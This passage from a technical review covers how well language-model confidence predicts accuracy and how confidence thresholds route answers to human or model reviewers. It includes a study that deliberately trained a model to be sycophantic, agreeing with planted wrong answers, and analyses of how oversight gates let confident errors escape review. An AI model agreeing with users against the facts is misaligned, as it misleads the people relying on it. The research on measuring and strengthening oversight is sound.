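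The method at first raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22%. But if nearly every question ends with a unanimous answer and about 78% of the answers are wrong, agreement can hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. Yang and colleagues did not calculate an AUROC. Their remedy gives less training weight to questions whose samples contain very few different answers.

Another worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Sahoo tested whether training a model to be sycophantic would make its confidence less reliable on unrelated questions. The training gave Qwen3-8B one point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, took away a point for contradicting it, and added up to half a point for words that express certainty. After 750 training steps, Sahoo measured the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options in 1,000 MMLU questions.

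Calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for a version fine-tuned on correct trivia answers and 0.103 for the sycophantic version. The 0.006 increase from the original to the sycophantic version could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so this experiment didn't show the "calibration collapse" in the paper's title. The gap between confidence and accuracy looked widest at high confidence, but that is overconfidence, and Sahoo didn't report whether more confident answers were still more likely to be correct.

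The small effect doesn't prove that sycophantic training is harmless. Before training, the model often corrected the planted errors, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance weakened the treatment. Longer or stronger training might have had more effect.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Fine-tuning can also train self-assessment directly. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. They kept whole topics out of training, so a model might be trained on questions about surgery and pathology and then tested on ophthalmology.

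Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the held-out topics, where accuracy means the probability a model gave to the correct option. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it improved for every model and dataset. Part of the gain may come from a change of method, because the 0.04 is based on a number each model stated in words, while the 0.73 is based on a probe on its activations, which the researchers trained together with weights added to the model. Alves and Vermeersch also got much better rankings from a probe than from stated confidence, without retraining the model.

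Yax and colleagues then examined what the models had learned to predict. They compared the trained confidence with accuracy and also with consistency, a measure based on the spread of the model's probabilities over the options:

consistency = 1 − entropy ÷ log(number of options)

A model that assigns 95% probability to one of four options and splits the rest evenly has a consistency of about 0.82, whichever option is right. Its accuracy on that question is 0.95 if the favoured option is right and below 0.02 if another one is.

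On medical topics outside the training data, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more closely with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high both for questions the model reliably got right and for many on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. It was lower for questions in between, so it formed a U shape when plotted against accuracy. The probe never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although the model's actual accuracy was lower on many questions.

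On arithmetic, by contrast, trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the held-out questions resembled the training questions: they were easy multiplications, and training had included harder multiplications as well as easy additions and subtractions. When the researchers tested arithmetic-trained models on questions about medicine or academic subjects, confidence again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the datasets, the further a question was from the nearest training examples, the more confidence resembled consistency (a correlation of 0.49).

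The training therefore taught the models where they tend to succeed or fail on familiar kinds of question, which can expose even a repeated error. On unfamiliar topics, it mostly taught them to report how concentrated their probabilities were. That is useful because concentrated answers are usually right, but like agreement between repeated answers, it can miss errors the model makes consistently. The researchers suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors from its internal state, since its false beliefs can be as strong as its true ones.

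The left side of the U is a reversal like the one Koriat found in people, and again the questions where it occurs can be identified only by using the answer key. Across all the held-out medical questions, the relation between confidence and accuracy was strongly positive.

There is good evidence, at least for small open models, that confidence predicts accuracy less well after fine-tuning and on unfamiliar data. The AUROC of Qwen's best signal dropped by about 0.2 when it moved from filings to news or tweets, and rewarding only correctness left another Qwen model's stated confidence close to chance. The evidence that higher confidence can go with lower accuracy is much weaker. In the clearest case, on news and tweets, answers were less accurate when the samples were unanimous than when they were slightly divided. This matters because unanimous answers are the ones a strict threshold accepts.

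## Sending only low-confidence answers to review

When a system sends only answers below a confidence threshold to review, nobody checks the answers above it. This saves effort if most errors fall below the threshold, but if most fall above it, reviewers miss most of the errors.

### Chow's rule

The usual justification for a gate is a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970, in work on pattern recognition. Suppose that a wrong answer costs L, and that a check costs R and always finds the right answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it costs (1 − p) × L on average. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

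(1 − p) × L > R, which is the same as p < 1 − R ÷ L

If an error costs five times as much as a check, the system should accept answers with a probability above 0.8 and review the rest. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) discusses the same threshold and points out that the rule doesn't need the exact probability, only whether it is above 0.8. An answer is accepted whether its probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

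Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. A gate uses a confidence signal instead. Overconfidence alone does little harm, because the developer can move the threshold. If answers with a score of 0.95 are right 80% of the time, a developer who wants each accepted answer to have at least an 80% chance of being right can set the threshold at 0.95 instead of 0.8. But this works only if risk never rises with confidence. Where accuracy falls as the score rises, no single threshold can separate the risky answers from the safe ones. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), earlier researchers found that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates are far off, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

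Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer is right with probability h, a check reduces the expected loss from errors by (h − p) × L, so it is worthwhile only when that amount exceeds R. An ordinary gate uses the model's confidence but not h.

### The 1,000 answers behind a gate

In the invented example of 1,000 answers, 320 have low confidence and 100 are in an inverted region. Suppose a gate sends the 320 low-confidence answers to reviewers who correct every error they see. The last column shows the expected result if the reviewers checked 320 randomly chosen answers instead.

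| | Errors | Caught by the gate | Caught by random review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers (900) | 150 | 120 | 48 |
| Inverted region (100) | 68 | 8 | 22 |
| All answers (1,000) | 218 | 128 | 70 |

Overall, the gate catches almost twice as many errors as random review, but inside the region it catches about a third as many. This is partly because it sends only 20 of the region's answers to review, compared with 32 under random review. Those 20 also include only 8 errors, while a random 20 from the region would include about 14. The region contains a tenth of the inputs but 60 of the 90 errors that escape. After review, 97% of the ordinary answers are right, compared with 40% in the region.

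Reviewers could not detect the problem from their records, because the error rates differ only among the answers they never see. They find errors in 8 of the 20 answers they review from the region and in 120 of the 300 from elsewhere, which is 40% in both cases.

If an error costs five times as much as a check, Chow's rule sends an answer to review when its chance of being right is below 80%. High-confidence answers are right 87% of the time overall, so someone who doesn't know about the region would accept them. Inside the region, high-confidence answers are right 25% of the time and low-confidence answers 60% of the time, so reviewers should check every answer there.

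### Gates with human reviewers

Google DeepMind tested this kind of gate as a way for people and AI to oversee other AI systems together. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a model that searches the web and rates whether a sentence is accurate. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini and used agreement among the samples as the measure of confidence. The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of several human raters was right on 80.6%.

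The researchers accepted the model's rating when its agreement was above 0.62 and used the human vote otherwise, which raised accuracy to 89.3%. On the 280 sentences that went to people, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model. The 89.3% may be slightly optimistic, because the threshold was among the best on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. When the raters could also see web evidence the model had found, but not its verdict, accuracy rose to 91.3%.

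Just over half of the model's errors never reached a person, although its confidence was fairly well calibrated. It made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were among the 1,638 ratings that the gate accepted. Sending the accepted sentences to people too would on average have made the ratings worse, because the human vote was right on about 82% of those sentences and the model on about 92%.

Later studies found less benefit. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on questions from nine sources, including long documents, expert knowledge and the detection of deception. Their gate raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model's confidence had a similar distribution for right and wrong answers, and people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On a set of questions where the model was least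 confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, while unassisted people were right 28.4% of the time. Under Chow's rule, h was lower than p, so human review would have added errors even if it were free.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for a better rule. They collected 35,613 human judgements on 3,957 items, including agents' plans that might be unsafe and conversations that might contain deception. The majority vote of unassisted raters was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right on 65.3%. A rule that always picked the right source when either was right would have reached 78.0%. The researchers then tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human–model pairing. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below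 that of the better source alone.

The confidence signals were informative overall, though these tests did not examine inverted regions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. The gates failed because the reviewers were no more accurate than the model on the answers they received, and moderately informative confidence is not enough in that case. Shi and colleagues also warn that a gate may prevent people from ever seeing confidently wrong answers, so they recommend testing new forms of assistance on those answers.

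### Gates between models

A gate can also pass low-confidence answers to another model. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes a cascade that tries models in sequence and uses the first one whose confidence is high enough. Such cascades are popular because they need no retraining, and they often do as well as more complicated methods.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a cascade for judging which of two responses is better. The first judge was Jev, the TypeSafe AI model that Wu and Xiao also tested. It returns a probability for each possible verdict and no explanation. Li and colleagues showed Jev each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the probabilities. They accepted the more probable verdict if its average probability was at least 0.9, and otherwise used the verdict of GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much per judgement.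 They chose the threshold using 96 pairs and tested it on 1,610 others.

| Test pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 Astra alone | Sent to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mostly everyday preferences (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% |
| JudgeBench, difficult factual and technical questions (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31% |

The pairs sent to GPT-6 Astra contained 85% of Jev's errors, and the cascade cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 Astra for everything. The cascade could outperform the stronger model because the two models made mistakes on different pairs. This is good evidence that a gate can work when confidence ranks answers well and the second judge is much better on difficult cases.

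Jev's confidence was less reliable when the worse response was written more elaborately. Its AUROC on such pairs was 0.76, compared with 0.84 when both responses had the same style. Among verdicts with confidence of 0.9 or higher, 7.9% were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better response was the more elaborate one. But confidence did not run opposite to accuracy, since only 5 of the 354 verdicts at 0.99 or higher were wrong. These pairs also aren't a region in the strict sense, because identifying them requires knowing which response is worse.

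Jev's confidence was uninformative when the judges had to detect false statements in general responses without a reference text, a condition anyone can recognize in advance. Jev agreed with the human labels on 53.5% of 200 responses, with an average confidence of 0.91 and an AUROC of 0.498. No confidence threshold helps there, and neither does escalating to a stronger model such as GPT-5.4, which agreed with 56.0% of the labels. However, 200 responses are too few to rule out a modest relation between confidence and accuracy in either direction.

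#### An overseer that wrongly rejects good work

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on checking restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation was either correct or broke one of the customer's requirements, and the reviews always contained evidence of any violation. The models caught nearly every planted error but also rejected many correct recommendations. For Qwen3-Next-80B, wrong rejections rose from 58% to 96% when the recommendation came with a detailed account of the checks supposedly behind it and the reviews did not name the restaurants.

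This model's average confidence was 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. That half-point difference would hardly help in choosing which answers to review. Confidence was more useful in three of the other models, where it averaged 6.6 to 15.7 points lower for wrong rejections than for correct acceptances. A confidence threshold would also have to separate wrong rejections from correct ones, and these averages don't show whether it could.

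The verdict itself was a better guide to risk. Half the recommendations contained an error, and at the reported rates about 29% of all rejections were wrong but almost no acceptances were. Sending every rejection to a person would have caught nearly all the mistakes, but would have meant reviewing about 70% of the verdicts.

#### A cascade that lost to its middle model

Ding's study of repeated answers tested a cascade of three OpenAI models of increasing size. When a smaller model's samples disagreed too much, the question went to a larger one. On GPQA, the cascade's best accuracy was 36%, slightly better than the 34% from passing questions on at random. But using the middle model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every question gave 40%, while using the largest gave 33%. The cascade sent difficult questions to a model that was more consistent but no more accurate, so escalation could make the answers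 worse.

Confidence can be good enough to rank one model's answers but still inadequate for choosing between models, because the first model's confidence does not measure how accurate the next model is on the questions it receives. Althoubi found a similar gap between ranking answers and making decisions when using confidence to weight the votes of repeated answers. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test did significantly better than an ordinary majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons.

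### How people respond to confident wording

Chatbot users make a similar choice when they decide whether to look up an answer, often based on how confident its wording sounds. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with a phrase expressing certainty or doubt in each answer. About 15% of GPT-4o's answers with the most confident wording, such as "I am 100% sure", were wrong, compared with 39% and 49% for two Llama 3.1 models.

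Earlier research found that English-language models were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty, which would be an inversion. Here, GPT-4o was instead slightly more accurate when its wording was strong, and the Llama models were about equally accurate whatever their wording.

The researchers showed bilingual participants hard geography questions with only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's". From the question and this wording alone, participants chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves. They relied on the model less when the wording was hedged, but when it was strong, they relied on the model often enough to run a high risk of accepting errors. GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese than in English, which might have protected Japanese speakers, but participants were also more likely to disregard hedges in Japanese.

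People rely even more on plain statements than on strongly worded ones, and models' answers seldom include a confidence rating unless someone asks for one. Readers who check only the answers that sound unsure can therefore miss a plainly worded wrong answer, even if the model would have given it a low confidence rating when asked.

Professional review doesn't remove the problem. On the 280 sentences that Jain and colleagues' gate sent to people, showing raters the model's verdict and confidence made them less accurate where the model was wrong, even though the model's agreement on these sentences was never above 62%. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. But once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing the full explanation,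 verdict and confidence lowered it.

Shi and colleagues hid the model's confidence and showed raters three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. On questions Sonnet had got wrong by itself, the raters' majority vote was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% without assistance. The raters were not assigned at random, so the assistance may not explain the whole difference. If it does, this kind of help removes many of the corrections that human review is supposed to provide.

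### Screening for unfamiliar inputs

The kind of screen that Zheng and colleagues recommend compares each new input with the data developers used to set the threshold. If the two differ too much, the screen stops the gate from accepting answers automatically.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that setting new thresholds is the cautious choice after a screen detects a change, though it saved little accuracy in their test. They tested their cascade on 570 pairs from two new sets of difficult questions. With new thresholds based on 100 graded pairs from each set, the cascade matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly while sending it 74% of the pairs. The old threshold of 0.9 would have sent only 60% and lowered accuracy by half a point, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

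The same check is needed when the model changes. Althoubi fitted a formula for predicting correctness to Google's Gemma models and applied it to Olmo models. Its calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a formula fitted to Olmo. Most formulas transferred between families still ranked answers well, but a threshold set on the old model could accept many more errors than intended.

A screen for unfamiliar questions cannot catch errors on questions that look familiar. Questions about famous people or popular beliefs resemble those a model usually answers well, and a word such as "Trademarks" looks ordinary even when a contract redefines it. DeepSeek's stated confidence also failed on redefined words in Wu and Xiao's experiment, so a screen would add the least in the cases where stated confidence was least reliable.

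### Adding a second model from another family

An ordinary cascade accepts the first model's confident answers as final, so the second model never receives the confident errors. To catch them, the second model would have to check accepted answers too. For the cascade of Jev and GPT-6 Astra, that would mean running the expensive model on every input, which would eliminate the saving.

A checking model can help considerably if it is cheap enough. Suppose it answers all 680 questions that the gate accepted in the invented example, and human reviewers see every answer it disagrees with. If it agrees with 90% of the right answers and repeats half of the wrong ones, reviewers see 104 more answers and catch 45 of the 90 remaining errors. If it instead repeats 90% of the wrong answers, they see 68 more answers and catch only 9 errors.

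As with cross-model probes, the benefit depends on how many errors the models share. GPT-6 Astra corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench and repeated the other 15. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which Li and colleagues also cite, three inexpensive language models graded responses against a list of criteria and repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. As a result, a cascade that started with Jev saved money but was barely more accurate than the best single judge.

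People may provide a more independent check on a model than another model does, even one from a different developer. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60, while people's errors had a correlation of only 0.41 with either model's. Choosing the correct answer whenever either model gave it would have reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78% to 79% when pairing people with one of the models.

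### Learning when to defer

Developers can also use graded cases to learn which confidence scores need review, rather than assume that higher confidence is safer. CoDoC, a medical system from 2023, takes this approach. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes it as using an AI tool's confidence scores to combine the strengths of the tool and radiologists. For each band of scores, such a system compares how often the tool and the clinicians were right on past cases, then uses whichever did better.

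A learned rule can repair a reversal that appears in the data as a whole. In the invented example of names extracted from text, 60% of the names that appeared in four of five samples were correct, but only 45% of those that appeared in all five. If a reviewer gets 55% right at every level of agreement, a learned rule accepts the names that appear four times and sends those that appear five times to review, which no single threshold can do.

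But the method misses a reversal that the average hides. In the example of 1,000 answers, suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time. The model is right on 87% of its high-confidence answers and 60% of its low-confidence ones, so a rule learned from score bands accepts the high-confidence answers and sends the rest to review, as the ordinary gate did. If the developers also divide the cases by region, they find that the model's accuracy inside the region is below 80% in both bands, and the rule sends all the answers in that region to review.

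The liver study also used a learned decision model. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Combining them cut the number of cases a radiologist had to assess by 74% to 92%. Results were weaker on broader tasks, where Shi and colleagues fitted formulas that used both human and model confidence to predict which of the two would be right. These formulas did not consistently do better than taking the answer with the higher confidence.

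### Guarantees on average and inside a region

Some methods choose the threshold to provide a mathematical guarantee. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a cascade of judges in which the user sets how often accepted verdicts must agree with human preferences. The system accepts a verdict only if the judge is confident enough, and otherwise passes the case to a stronger judge. On part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human choices between chatbot responses, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the cases. GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement there, even though it costs much more than models used in the cascade, such as Mistral-7B.

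Guarantees of this kind usually rest on a sample of graded cases, and they hold for future cases drawn from the same mix. They limit the average error rate over everything the system accepts, which is

average accuracy = sum over groups of (group's share of accepted answers × group's accuracy)

The gate in the invented example accepts 600 ordinary answers, of which 95% are right, and 80 from the inverted region, of which 25% are right. In total, 590 of the 680 accepted answers are right, or about 87%. A guarantee of at least 85% accuracy would be true, even though three quarters of the accepted answers from the inverted region would be wrong.

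Even on average, the guarantee can fail if the mix of questions changes. If the region grew from 10% to 30% of the inputs and nothing else changed, accuracy among accepted answers would fall from 87% to 71%. Agreement with people also doesn't ensure accuracy, because a judge can agree with them on a popular misconception.

Li and colleagues found the same kind of imbalance in measured results. They chose thresholds expected to lose at most two points of accuracy compared with the stronger judge. When that judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, the chosen threshold gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench. Across all 1,610 pairs, the loss was about 0.1 points, because RewardBench supplied 83% of them.

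They then simulated choosing a threshold many times, with GPT-6 Astra as the stronger judge. When they used the estimated loss directly, the chosen threshold lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of trials. With about 100 graded pairs, requiring a cautious upper estimate of the loss to stay within two points reduced this to about 5%, and setting a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced it to 0.6%.

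Applying a guarantee separately to each region would also handle an inverted region correctly. No threshold there gives 85% accuracy, so the method would accept nothing and send every answer to review. But someone has to identify the region first and grade enough answers from it. If the guarantee applies to each of ten known topics, accuracy can still fall below 85% on a small group of questions within one of them.

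### Reversing the threshold

Even if wrong answers have higher confidence, it would be a serious mistake for the gate to review high-confidence answers and accept the rest across all 1,000 answers. Reviewers would check 680 answers and catch 90 errors, compared with about 148 if they checked 680 at random.

Reversing the gate only inside the region works much better. With the original budget of 320 checks, reviewers could check the region's 80 high-confidence answers and 240 of the 300 ordinary low-confidence ones, catching about 156 errors instead of 128. But 40% of the region's low-confidence answers are also wrong, so reversal is the best policy there only if a check costs between 40% and 75% as much as an error. If a check costs less than 40% as much, reviewers should check everything in the region.

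If someone draws the region too wide, then for every 100 ordinary answers wrongly included, the reversed gate would require about 33 more checks than the normal one and catch 10 fewer errors.

Reversing the gate is also unsuitable for many of the groups in which confidence seems to fail. Nobody can reverse it for blond men alone, since only the answer key shows which men are blond. Reversing it for all photographs of men in the earlier example would send the answers that are right 98% of the time to review and accept those that are right 60% of the time. For redefined words, DeepSeek's stated confidence was not clearly inverted, so a reversed gate might do no better than choosing answers to review at random.

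A developer therefore needs graded answers from both sides of the threshold before reversing it. An ordinary gate sends only low-confidence answers to be graded, so the developer can't tell from its records that a region is inverted unless someone also audits a random sample of the accepted answers.

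## How evaluations should sample for confident errors

Grading a random sample of everything the model produces gives a fair estimate of overall accuracy. But the sample will contain few answers from any small region, so it provides little evidence of how often a gate accepts wrong answers there.

Suppose a region has the same proportions as the invented one but makes up only 1% of the inputs a system receives in use. As before, 80% of its answers pass the threshold, and only 25% of those are right. A random sample of 1,000 answers will include about 10 from the region, of which about 8 will pass. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n answers is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), which is about 15 percentage points when p is 0.25 and n is 8. The chance that at least half of the 8 answers will be right is about one in nine.

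The region hardly affects the overall error rate either. If the gate also accepts 80% of answers elsewhere and 5% of those are wrong, the region raises the error rate among accepted answers from 5% to 5.7%. With 800 accepted answers in the sample, the standard error of that rate is 0.8 percentage points, so an evaluator could not tell from the rate that anything was wrong.

An evaluator who grades 300 inputs sampled from the region will get about 240 accepted answers, which reduces the standard error to about 3 points. The larger sample also shrinks the margin of error on the region's AUROC from about ±0.29 with 10 answers to ±0.05 with 300. The true AUROC is 0.37, so the smaller margin is enough to exclude 0.5.

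### Weighting the results back to real traffic

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the inputs into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The evaluator can label a much larger fraction of a small stratum than of a large one, as long as they correct for this when estimating overall performance.

| | Share of traffic | Graded | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Weight per answer |
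|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 1% | 300 | 240 | 180 | 0.033 |
| Everything else | 99% | 700 | 560 | 28 | 1.414 |

Without weighting, the error rate among accepted answers would be 208 ÷ 800, or 26%. Each answer's weight is its stratum's share of traffic divided by the stratum's share of the sample. With these weights, the errors add up to 45.6 and the accepted answers to 800, which gives the true rate of 5.7%. The standard error is 0.9 points, compared with 0.8 for 1,000 random labels, so sampling the region more heavily barely reduces overall precision. For a pooled AUROC, the weight of each pair of a right and a wrong answer is the product of their two weights.

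An evaluator can learn that the region is 1% of traffic without grading any answers, because the region's defining feature is visible in the inputs. If inputs can belong to two regions at once, such as a question about a famous person that also involves a popular myth, the evaluator should record each input's probability of selection under the sampling plan and weight the input by the reciprocal. Questions written specially for a test have no such probability, so they can show that an error exists but not how often users encounter it.

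#### When a sample contains no errors

The error rate can be above zero even when a sample contains no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3 ÷ n, known as the rule of three. With 300 accepted answers and no errors, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. With 8 answers the approximation is rough, and the exact limit is 31%.

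This limit applies to the average over everything sampled. If a region held 1% of accepted answers and all of them were wrong, a random sample of 300 accepted answers would still have a 5% chance of including none of them.

### How trick questions produce overconfidence

An evaluator looking for confident errors can overcorrect by choosing questions so misleading that any answerer would look overconfident. Psychologists studying people argued about this problem for years.

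By the 1980s, many experiments had found that people are overconfident about general knowledge. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that the questions were partly responsible. In their theory, someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger relies on a cue, such as whether a city has a football team in the top division. When only one of two large West German cities had such a team, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. A person who has learned this will be about 91% confident, and will be right about that often if the pairs are chosen at random. But people who write quizzes like surprising questions, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong (the answer is Rome). On questions chosen this way, the cues fail more often than usual, while confidence stays the same.

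To test this, the researchers drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students about all 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study.

| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, chosen by quiz writers | 66.7% | 52.9% |
| Random pairs of cities | 70.8% | 71.7% |

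Overconfidence was about 14 points on the quiz questions and disappeared on the random pairs of cities. The subject matter could have caused the difference, so the researchers picked 50 city questions that were as difficult for the students as the 50 quiz questions. Overconfidence returned on these, so choosing questions by how often people got them wrong was enough to make the same students look overconfident about the same cities.

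The students seemed to know that quizzes are tricky. When asked how many of the 50 general-knowledge questions they had got right, they were off by only about one on average, though they were overconfident about the individual answers. They underestimated their score on the city questions by about nine in every 50.

The choice of quiz questions produced overconfidence, but higher confidence still went with higher accuracy. Answers given with complete certainty were right 72% of the time, compared with 58% for answers given with about 85% confidence.

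#### The replies

Juslin also found almost no overconfidence on randomly drawn questions in 1994. But Griffin and Tversky had objected in 1992 that the random city questions were easier, and people tend to be more overconfident on harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain the result. In their own study of US states, people were overconfident when comparing populations (68% of answers right), voting rates (51%) and education levels (49%). Brenner and colleagues, among others, later found overconfidence on other sets of difficult questions.

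Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, pooled 130 sets of results. They counted a set as representative only if its researchers had sampled at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world.

| | 95 selected sets | 35 representative sets |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
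| Overconfidence on hard sets matched for accuracy | 10 points | 5 points |

The last row is a partial answer to Griffin and Tversky. Selected questions produced twice as much overconfidence as equally hard representative ones, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. But there were still five points of overconfidence on the hard representative sets, so selection can't fully explain it either.

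Juslin and colleagues attribute much of that remainder to how overconfidence is measured. On a two-option question, the confidence scale starts at 50%, so someone who is right half the time can appear overconfident but never underconfident. Overconfidence is also calculated as confidence minus accuracy, so if a sample happens to contain unusually hard questions, measured accuracy falls and measured overconfidence rises by the same amount. In their own representative data, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After they corrected for both problems, it fell by 2 points, which was not clearly different from zero.

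A model will nearly always show overconfidence in a region where it does badly, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy there is weak evidence of anything more than difficulty. Chance errors can also make a region look hard and inflate its measured overconfidence. To avoid counting those errors twice, an evaluator can use half of the graded answers to decide whether a region is hard and the other half to measure overconfidence.

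### Defining regions by features of the input

Choosing questions by whether the model got them wrong can do more than exaggerate overconfidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence and 400 with 60% confidence. The table shows the effect of keeping only some of these answers.

| Answers kept | Average confidence | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 78% | 78% | 0.71 |
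| All 220 wrong answers and 220 random right ones | 74% | 50% | 0.71 |
| The 60 wrong answers at 90% and 60 random right ones | 85% | 50% | 0.35 |

Keeping too many wrong answers makes the model look overconfident by 24 points but leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of right and wrong answers. Keeping only the confident errors makes the same well-behaved model look inverted.

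A region of questions has to be identifiable before grading. The evaluator then samples from it at random and keeps every sampled question, including the ones the model gets right. TruthfulQA broke this rule by discarding questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly.

The knowledge contrast sets of Wang and colleagues also select on correctness, since one checkpoint must be right and the other wrong. Accuracy across the two checkpoints is therefore always 50%. If both are perfectly calibrated, one with 80% confidence and the other with 60%, their average confidence is 70% and they look overconfident by 20 points. To correct for this, the researchers adjust each pair of confidences before measuring calibration.

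Lists of popular myths have a similar problem, because they include only false beliefs. Such questions can be recognized by their popular answers, but in Koriat's experiment the popular answer was usually right. A fair test of questions with popular answers would sample both true and false beliefs, in roughly the proportions in which users ask about them.

### Finding candidate regions

Evaluators can choose some questions based on known causes of confident errors. They can sort questions by the Wikipedia page views of the person mentioned, by how often the names in the question and the model's answer appear in the same articles, or by whether a document redefines a common word. They can also take topics from lists of myths and add popular beliefs that are true. It is best to fix the cut-offs before grading, because trying many cut-offs afterwards will eventually turn up one that makes confidence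 look inverted.

When a developer updates a model, the questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong may share a topic or a form of wording. If they do, the evaluator can sample new questions with that feature. The evaluator can also treat all the questions on which the two versions disagree as a region to sample, because disagreement is visible before grading.

#### Random audits of accepted answers

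An audit of accepted answers can reveal causes of error that nobody has thought of. In the invented example of 1,000 answers, a random audit of 100 accepted answers would find about 13 errors, about 9 of them from the inverted region. Someone reading those 13 questions together would have a good chance of noticing what most of them have in common.

Audits are much worse at finding small regions. If the region is 1% of traffic, an audit of 500 accepted answers will find about 4 errors from the region and about 25 from elsewhere. The audit will still give a sound estimate of the gate's overall error rate, but the region will be hard to spot.

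#### Paying people to find confident errors

Random checks are even less efficient when the important errors are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a classifier that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the classifier correctly classifies 95% of the pages with hate speech and 95% of those without, someone would have to check about 20,000 random pages to find one that it missed. Those pages would also include about 1,000 false alarms.

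The researchers instead paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit pages that the classifier got wrong. The payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its mistake, up to 50 cents. In an early version of the task, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find. They then split the task in two, one for missed pages and one for false alarms.

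They compared the results with a common form of quality control, in which people check equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence.

| Classifier | Errors among checked pages | Errors among submitted pages |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

A quarter of the errors workers found were pages the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors from the ordinary checks were pages it had been unsure about. The errors workers found also seemed to follow patterns, since a new classifier trained on some of them did well on the rest.

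These percentages are not error rates for the classifier, because people were searching for its mistakes. They also make the search look somewhat more efficient than it was, because workers could see how the classifier labeled many pages and then submit only the promising ones.

#### Searching automatically

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that chooses which confident answers a person should grade. It takes all answers above a confidence threshold (0.65 in the experiments) and groups them by similar features and similar confidence. Each group has a short description that a person can read.

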